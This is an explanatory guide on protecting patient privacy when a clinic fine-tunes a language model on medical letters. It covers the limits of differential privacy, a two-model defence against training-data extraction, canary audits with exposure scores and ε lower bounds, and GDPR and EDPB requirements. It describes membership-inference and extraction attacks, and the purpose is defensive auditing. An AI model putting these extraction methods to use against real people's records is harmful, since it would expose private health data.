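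These tighter limits can also make models more useful. Kulynych and colleagues needed about 20% less noise when they set it to match a given level of risk instead of a given ε. Accuracy on one text-classification task rose from 52% to 70%.

The critics are right that ε = 8 on its own is a weak guarantee for patients, particularly if it covers only single letters, but that is no reason for a clinic to prefer a method with no guarantee. As Cyffers argues, such methods are no easier to interpret, and they can fail when someone finds a new attack or combines several releases. The clinic should set the privacy budget per patient, publish δ and the unit of privacy along with ε, and attack its own model to measure how much it leaks in practice.

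### What the guarantee leaves out

Differential privacy hides what is specific to one record, so it doesn't protect a secret that many records share. If 3,000 letters end with a doctor's private mobile number, the model can learn the number just as it learns the clinic's address. Treating all of a patient's letters as one record doesn't prevent this, because the number appears in many patients' letters. It also doesn't fully protect Anna if her brother's letters mention her epilepsy as part of his family history, since those letters count as his.

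The privacy budget affects how often a fact must appear before a private model learns it. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on invented facts for 15 passes. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With ε = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass, and with ε = 13 or less, the model learned none of the facts even at that frequency. The model and dataset were small, so the clinic can't assume that a number in 60 letters is safe. The group bound is too weak to guarantee it, since the combined budget for 60 records at ε = 13 is 780.

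The model can also reveal something about Anna through what it learned from other people's letters. If it learns from thousands of letters that a certain drug treats epilepsy, anyone who knows that Anna takes the drug can use the model to guess her diagnosis. The model would have learned the connection without her letter, so this doesn't violate the guarantee.

The guarantee doesn't cover documents in the prompt either. If the clinic's software retrieves Anna's letter and the model repeats it, the noise added during training doesn't protect it. Researchers are developing private forms of retrieval, but Ramesh and colleagues note that a guarantee is hard to maintain over many queries.

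Private fine-tuning also does not remove what the base model learned in pretraining. *VaultGemma* warns that calling a privately fine-tuned model "private" can create a false sense of security, because the label applies only to the fine-tuning data. If Anna once posted her letter on a patient forum, the base model may have memorised it during pretraining. Cyffers argues that when private data also appears in the public pretraining data, the privacy accounting should include it.

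### A weaker guarantee against extraction

A clinic might accept that outsiders could tell whether a letter was in the training data, as long as they couldn't get the model to reproduce it. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (Segal, Elovici and Shabtai, February 2026) proposes a guarantee for that narrower aim. The method splits the training data into two parts, fine-tunes a separate model on each without adding noise, and combines the two models' predictions whenever a user asks a question.

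All of Anna's letters go into the same part, so one of the models never trains on them. For each possible next token, the software takes the lower of the two models' scores. If only one model has memorised her phone number, the other gives the next digit a low score, and the combined model uses that low score.

Doing this with ordinary probabilities works poorly. Suppose there are ten possible digits. The model that memorised the number gives the right digit a probability of 0.91 and each of the others 0.01, while the second model gives every digit 0.1. Taking the lower value for each digit leaves 0.1 for the right digit and 0.01 for each of the others. When these are scaled up to add to 1, the right digit has a probability of 0.53. It still stands out because the memorising model gave the wrong digits such low probabilities.

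Segal and colleagues therefore first divide each probability by that model's typical probability, the geometric mean over all tokens:

| | Memorising model | Second model | Lower value | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right digit | 58 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Each wrong digit | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.09 |

The right digit is now only slightly more probable than the others. The full method, called SCP-Δr, also compares each fine-tuned model with the base model. It keeps the ten tokens where fine-tuning made the most important difference and resets the rest to the base model's values. This removes most of the small changes that fine-tuning leaves across the vocabulary before the software combines the models.

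The guarantee limits how much the combined model r can favour any token y after a prompt x, compared with the model q that never saw the letter:

r(y | x) ÷ q(y | x) ≤ e^k × t_r(x) ÷ t_q(x)

Here t_r and t_q are the two models' typical probabilities, and k measures how much the two fine-tuned models disagree. The researchers found that k was at most 0.004 for 99% of prompts in their test, which makes e^k practically 1. They also expect the ratio of typical probabilities to be small for most prompts, but unlike ε, neither k nor this ratio is fixed in advance.

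They tested the method on models with 7 billion weights, mostly after 50 passes over the data to encourage memorisation. The last column shows how the ordinary model did on text it had not trained on:

| Test | Ordinary fine-tuned model | Combined model | Unseen text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-digit ID numbers recovered in full | 73% | Under 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| Average exposure of planted random words | 28 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
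| Next token of research abstracts recovered | 84% | 46% | 38% |
| Next token of stories recovered | 92% | 60% | 45% |

The method protected random secrets very well but running text less well, and the attack still did better on that text than on unseen text. The method didn't make the models less accurate at predicting new text. It runs three models for every token, but they can run at the same time, and each of the two fine-tuned models trains on only half the data.

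Segal and colleagues assume that no sensitive record, or anything equivalent to it, appears in both parts. If a letter in the other part quotes Anna's letter, both models may have memorised the same passage, in which case taking the lower score won't suppress it. The clinic would therefore have to put duplicates and relatives' letters in the same part. The limit applies to one token at a time, so small differences can add up over a letter of several hundred tokens, and someone who already has the letter may still be able to tell that the clinic trained on it.

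The method's greatest weakness is that it protects the letters only through the way the software combines the models. Each model's weights can still contain its entire half of the letters. The clinic could use the method for a chat window on its own server, where visitors see only the combined answers. But a partner hospital with copies of both models could query the one trained on Anna's letters.

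## Testing a fine-tuned model and meeting data protection law

A privacy budget sets a theoretical limit on what an attacker could learn. To find out what its model actually leaks, the clinic has to attack the model before releasing it. The clinic also needs the results as evidence, because European data protection law requires it to show how it protects patients' data.

### Planning the test before training

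The clinic has to plan the test before training starts, because the canaries must go into the training data and the comparison letters must stay out. *The Secret Sharer* introduced this kind of test in 2018 and applied it to Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting text in emails. The clinic's version could look like this:

1. Write letters about 400 invented patients, each with a random six-digit reference code. Add 200 of them, chosen at random, to the training data and keep the other 200 out.
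2. Choose some real patients at random and keep all their letters out too.
3. Fine-tune the model with the settings planned for release.
4. Show the model each invented letter up to the code, have it score all million possible codes, and note the rank of the true one.
5. Have the model continue the same text many times, and count how often it writes the full code.
6. Run a membership test that compares the letters in the training data with those left out.
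7. Repeat steps 4 and 5 on the base model.

The clinic should run these tests before it adds refusal training and filters. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) recommends planting canaries in the same run that produces the released model, so that the results apply to that model and the clinic doesn't have to pay for a second run.

Step 4 gives each canary an exposure score, which is log₂ of the number of possible secrets minus log₂ of the canary's rank:

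| Rank among a million codes | Exposure | Chance of ranking this high by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 1 in 2 |

Even if the model has memorised nothing, there is about an 18% chance that at least one of 200 codes will score 10 or more. The clinic should therefore compare all the planted codes with all the codes it left out, instead of looking only at the highest score.

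Some secrets have too many possible values to score them all. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, the codes planted in screenshots had almost nine trillion possible values, so the OpenAI researchers compared each true code with 19,999 random ones. This limited exposure to at most 14.3. A code that ranked first in this sample could still be less probable than hundreds of millions of others.

### How the choice of canaries changes the result

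Models hardly memorise details they can copy from the prompt, so an audit whose canaries show the code in the doctor's notes would miss the risk to details that appear only in the letter. The OpenAI researchers also tried giving the model the code in another form, such as binary digits, and this generally led to moderate memorisation. They advise testing each canary with its code visible, hidden and replaced by a different code.

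A canary's measured exposure also depends on how often it and the other canaries appear in the training data. When GPT-OSS-20B trained on codes that each appeared four times, their median exposure was 3.4, but this rose to 13.3, the maximum, when the data also included codes that appeared more often. An audit that mixes rare and frequent canaries may therefore overstate the risk to details that appear only a few times. The clinic should repeat its canaries about as often as details recur in its real letters.

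Mitchell and colleagues, at Google Research, compared several kinds of canary in a much larger audit. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on Enron emails for one pass, using a rank-64 adapter. For each kind of canary, they made 6,000 texts, planted half in the training data and kept the other half out. In their main test, each planted text appeared ten times, and the copies made up 6.4% of the training data. Their membership test used the base model as the reference.

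They also gave the model 50 tokens of each canary and checked how closely it reproduced the next ten. To account for lucky guesses, they subtracted the number of successes on canaries the model had never seen.

Their own canaries were emails written by a language model at a high temperature, a setting that makes improbable words more likely. These emails were unusual enough to stand out but close enough to ordinary language for an adapter to learn. With the strongest ones, the membership test perfectly separated planted canaries from unseen ones. Emails written at moderate temperatures worked best for extraction, beating every older design, including a template filled with invented names, addresses and phone numbers.

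The best canary also depended on the size of the adapter. In tests on the smaller Gemma 3 1B, a rank-4 adapter memorised fairly ordinary text most easily, while a rank-64 adapter memorised less ordinary text better. With full fine-tuning, the model memorised even random tokens. A clinic that used random strings to test a small adapter could therefore underestimate the risk to its letters.

Mitchell and colleagues also tested whether an organisation can safely share text generated by a fine-tuned model while keeping the model private. They generated 100,000 emails, trained a second model on them and tested the second model for the original canaries. Their tests could still detect which canaries the first model had trained on, and the second model could complete some of them. The signal was much weaker than with direct access to the first model, so keeping that model private helped. The clinic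 could run the same test before sharing synthetic letters.

### Turning an attack into a lower bound on ε

A membership test can show that ε must be at least a certain size. In the definition of differential privacy, let S be all the results in which the attacker flags a letter as training data. The two probabilities in the definition are then the attack's true and false positive rates (TPR and FPR), so

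TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

and therefore

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) ÷ FPR)

If an attack finds 10% of the planted letters at a false positive rate of 0.1%, and δ is negligible, then ε is at least ln(0.10 ÷ 0.001) = ln 100, or about 4.6. If the clinic's software reported ε = 3, the clinic should look for a mistake, such as failing to draw batches at random.

These rates come from a limited number of canaries, so the clinic has to allow for chance. The last column gives a bound with 95% confidence, treating each canary as an independent trial:

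| Planted canaries flagged | Unseen canaries flagged | Bound from the measured rates | Bound allowing for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 of 3,000 | 3 of 3,000 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| 2,250 of 3,000 | 750 of 3,000 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | No limit | 3.3 |

With only 100 planted and 100 unseen canaries, even a perfect attack can't show that ε is above 3.3. Canaries in the same training run can also influence one another, so a strict bound needs a more careful calculation. The clinic should choose the threshold for flagging letters on a separate set of canaries, because picking the best threshold after seeing the results makes the attack look stronger than it was.

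The lower bound on ε also needs correcting when canaries are repeated. If each canary appeared ten times, a bound of 4.6 applies to ten records together. Ignoring δ, dividing by ten under the group rule gives a lower bound of only 0.46 for a single record.

*Empirical Privacy Variance* (2025) compared measured privacy bounds with guaranteed ones. The researchers fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 model on Enron emails with guaranteed limits of ε = 4 and ε = 8, then attacked it using planted canaries to measure a lower bound on ε. That bound was mostly above 1 with full fine-tuning and sometimes lower with LoRA. The true leakage could lie anywhere between the measured bound and the guaranteed limit.

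### Why a failed attack gives no upper bound

A failed attack may mean that the model leaks little, or that the attack was too weak. Mitchell and colleagues encountered this problem when they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on data containing each canary once, with so little noise that the formal guarantee was practically meaningless. They treated leakage as worrying if an attack could find 75% of canaries at a false positive rate of 25%, which implies that ε is at least ln 3, or about 1.1. Only attacks on their high-temperature canaries reached that threshold. A tester who used any of the older canary designs would have found no worrying leakage in the same model.

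Mitchell and colleagues conclude that a model has to pass such an audit to count as private, but passing is often not enough. A real patient's letter from the clinic may also be easier to identify than any canary, as the medical study by Knolle and colleagues showed for unusual records. Only a mathematical guarantee such as differential privacy gives an upper bound, and only if the software applies it correctly.

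The clinic should repeat the tests after every later training run, even if the new data contains no patient details, because such training can improve a model's recall of old data, as it did in Zhang and Mireshghallah's study. If the clinic keeps its list of planted and unseen canaries, it can rank them again to see whether the planted ones have become easier to recover. It needs new canaries for the new data.

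### Minimisation and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. The organisation that decides why and how to use personal data is the controller, and it must be able to prove that it follows the law. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, explained how this applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*. The opinion guides those authorities, but they still decide each case.

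To meet the GDPR's minimisation rule, the clinic should be able to explain why the model needs each kind of detail. It would be hard to justify including Anna Lindqvist's phone number, because the office software can fill that in. The EDPB tells authorities to check whether a developer considered using anonymous or pseudonymised data and, if the developer decided against it, why.

The GDPR also prohibits the use of health data, including the data in patient letters, unless one of a few exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that if an organisation collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Because the clinic collected the letters to treat patients, it may also have to show that training a model is compatible with that purpose. The EDPB's opinion mentions both issues but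 doesn't analyse them.

Patients can ask the clinic to erase their data in some cases, such as when it used the data unlawfully. For details that remain in the weights, the EDPB suggests letting people report memorised data so the developer can reproduce the leak and try unlearning. But the clinic would have to show that the unlearning worked, and current tests can't reliably show that.

If the clinic trained on letters unlawfully, an authority can fine it or order it to erase part of the training data. If erasing only part is impossible, the authority can order the clinic to delete the whole dataset, the model or both. The order has to be proportionate, and the authority may consider whether retraining would fix the problem. A clinic that can retrain without those letters therefore has a better chance of continuing to use a model.

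### When a model counts as anonymous

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous information. According to the EDPB, a model is not always anonymous just because it is a set of numbers, since its weights can retain information about people. A model designed to answer questions about people in its training data can't be anonymous. This would include a clinic model meant to give staff Anna's details from memory.

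For other models, authorities decide case by case. A model is anonymous only if two risks are insignificant for every person whose data trained it:

- someone could extract that person's data directly from the model, including by statistical inference
- someone could obtain the data by querying the model, whether or not they meant to

Authorities have to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost and time of an attack, the available technology and what else the attacker might know. A low average leakage rate isn't enough if a few patients remain exposed.

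An authority may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only employees can use, but it should also consider unintended access, such as theft. The EDPB also notes that filters and similar measures may do nothing against someone with direct access to the model.

Much like the audit research, the EDPB treats passing a test against well-known attacks as evidence of resistance to those attacks only. It lists membership inference, reconstruction and the reproduction of training data among the attacks a developer could test. It also calls for effective techniques such as differential privacy, but does not set a privacy budget that would make a model anonymous.

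The clinic should treat its fine-tuned model as personal data unless it has strong evidence that it isn't. Wrongly calling data anonymous can be expensive. Italy fined the health-data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymous data, according to *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026).

### Rulings and proposals through late 2026

On 4 September 2025, the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about pseudonymised data, not AI models. Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC, reports in *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026) that the EDPB took the ruling into account in new draft guidelines on anonymisation. The law firm Sidley writes in *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) that the draft follows the court's approach, under which the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for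 another.

For the clinic, this could mean that a copy of the model is personal data for a partner hospital with its own records on the same patients, but not for someone who has no realistic way to identify anyone from it. The clinic could not rely on this difference for its own copy, because it still has the letters.

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) were open for comments until 30 October 2026. Once final, they will replace the 2014 guidance that Opinion 28/2024 relies on, so some details of the anonymity test may change. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), also a draft, matter mainly to developers of base models, but their advice to consider synthetic data first and filter out unnecessary details would also suit the clinic.

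The EU is also negotiating changes to the GDPR as part of the Digital Omnibus package. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the current definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

The German news site KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes a proposed new article that would let organisations develop and run AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without people's consent. Many developers already rely on this basis, but its use for AI training is disputed. *AI* (2026), by the campaign group noyb, says the change would create "massive loopholes for AI". The proposal is not yet law. KIberblick expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations would follow. Under the current GDPR, a legitimate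 interest alone would not allow the clinic to train on health data, because it would also need one of the exceptions for such data.

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has drafted privacy guidelines for chatbots and AI agents. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guidelines address leaks of training data and that adoption was planned for November 2026.

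### Fine-tuning someone else's model

A clinic that fine-tunes another company's model on patient letters is normally the controller for that training, because it chose the letters and the purpose. The developer of the base model is responsible for the original training. A cloud service that trains the model on the clinic's instructions is usually a processor, meaning it handles the data on the clinic's behalf. If it also uses the letters to improve its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. The EDPB advises settling these roles before training starts.

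The clinic also has to check the base model. If that model contains personal data, an authority will ask whether the clinic looked into where the data came from and whether a court or authority had found that the developer broke the law. The check should be more thorough where the model poses a greater risk to the people in its original training data. For high-risk AI systems, the EU's AI Act requires a declaration that the system complies with data protection law. Authorities may take this declaration into account, but it doesn't prove compliance.

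If the clinic gives its model to a partner hospital, the hospital has to make the same checks on the clinic. The clinic should therefore write its documentation for both the authority and the hospital. The table applies the EDPB's list to the clinic:

| Evidence the EDPB looks for | What the clinic could record |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Its data protection impact assessment, the data protection officer's advice, and the attackers it considered |
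| Data sources and minimisation | Which letters it used, which details it removed and why it kept the rest |
| Protection during training | The base model, adapter rank, number of passes, and any privacy budget per patient with its δ |
| Amount of data compared with model size | For example, 8 million tokens of letters and 16.8 million adapter weights |
| Test reports | Who tested the model, when and how, with results for the base model and for failed attacks |
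| Information for other users of the model | Remaining risks, and which protections stop working if the recipient removes the filters |

If the clinic claims its model is anonymous but can't support the claim with such records, the authority may conclude that the clinic has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance. The clinic needs the records even if it doesn't claim anonymity, because it trained the model on personal data. It should update them whenever it retrains the model, changes who can use it or learns of a new attack.
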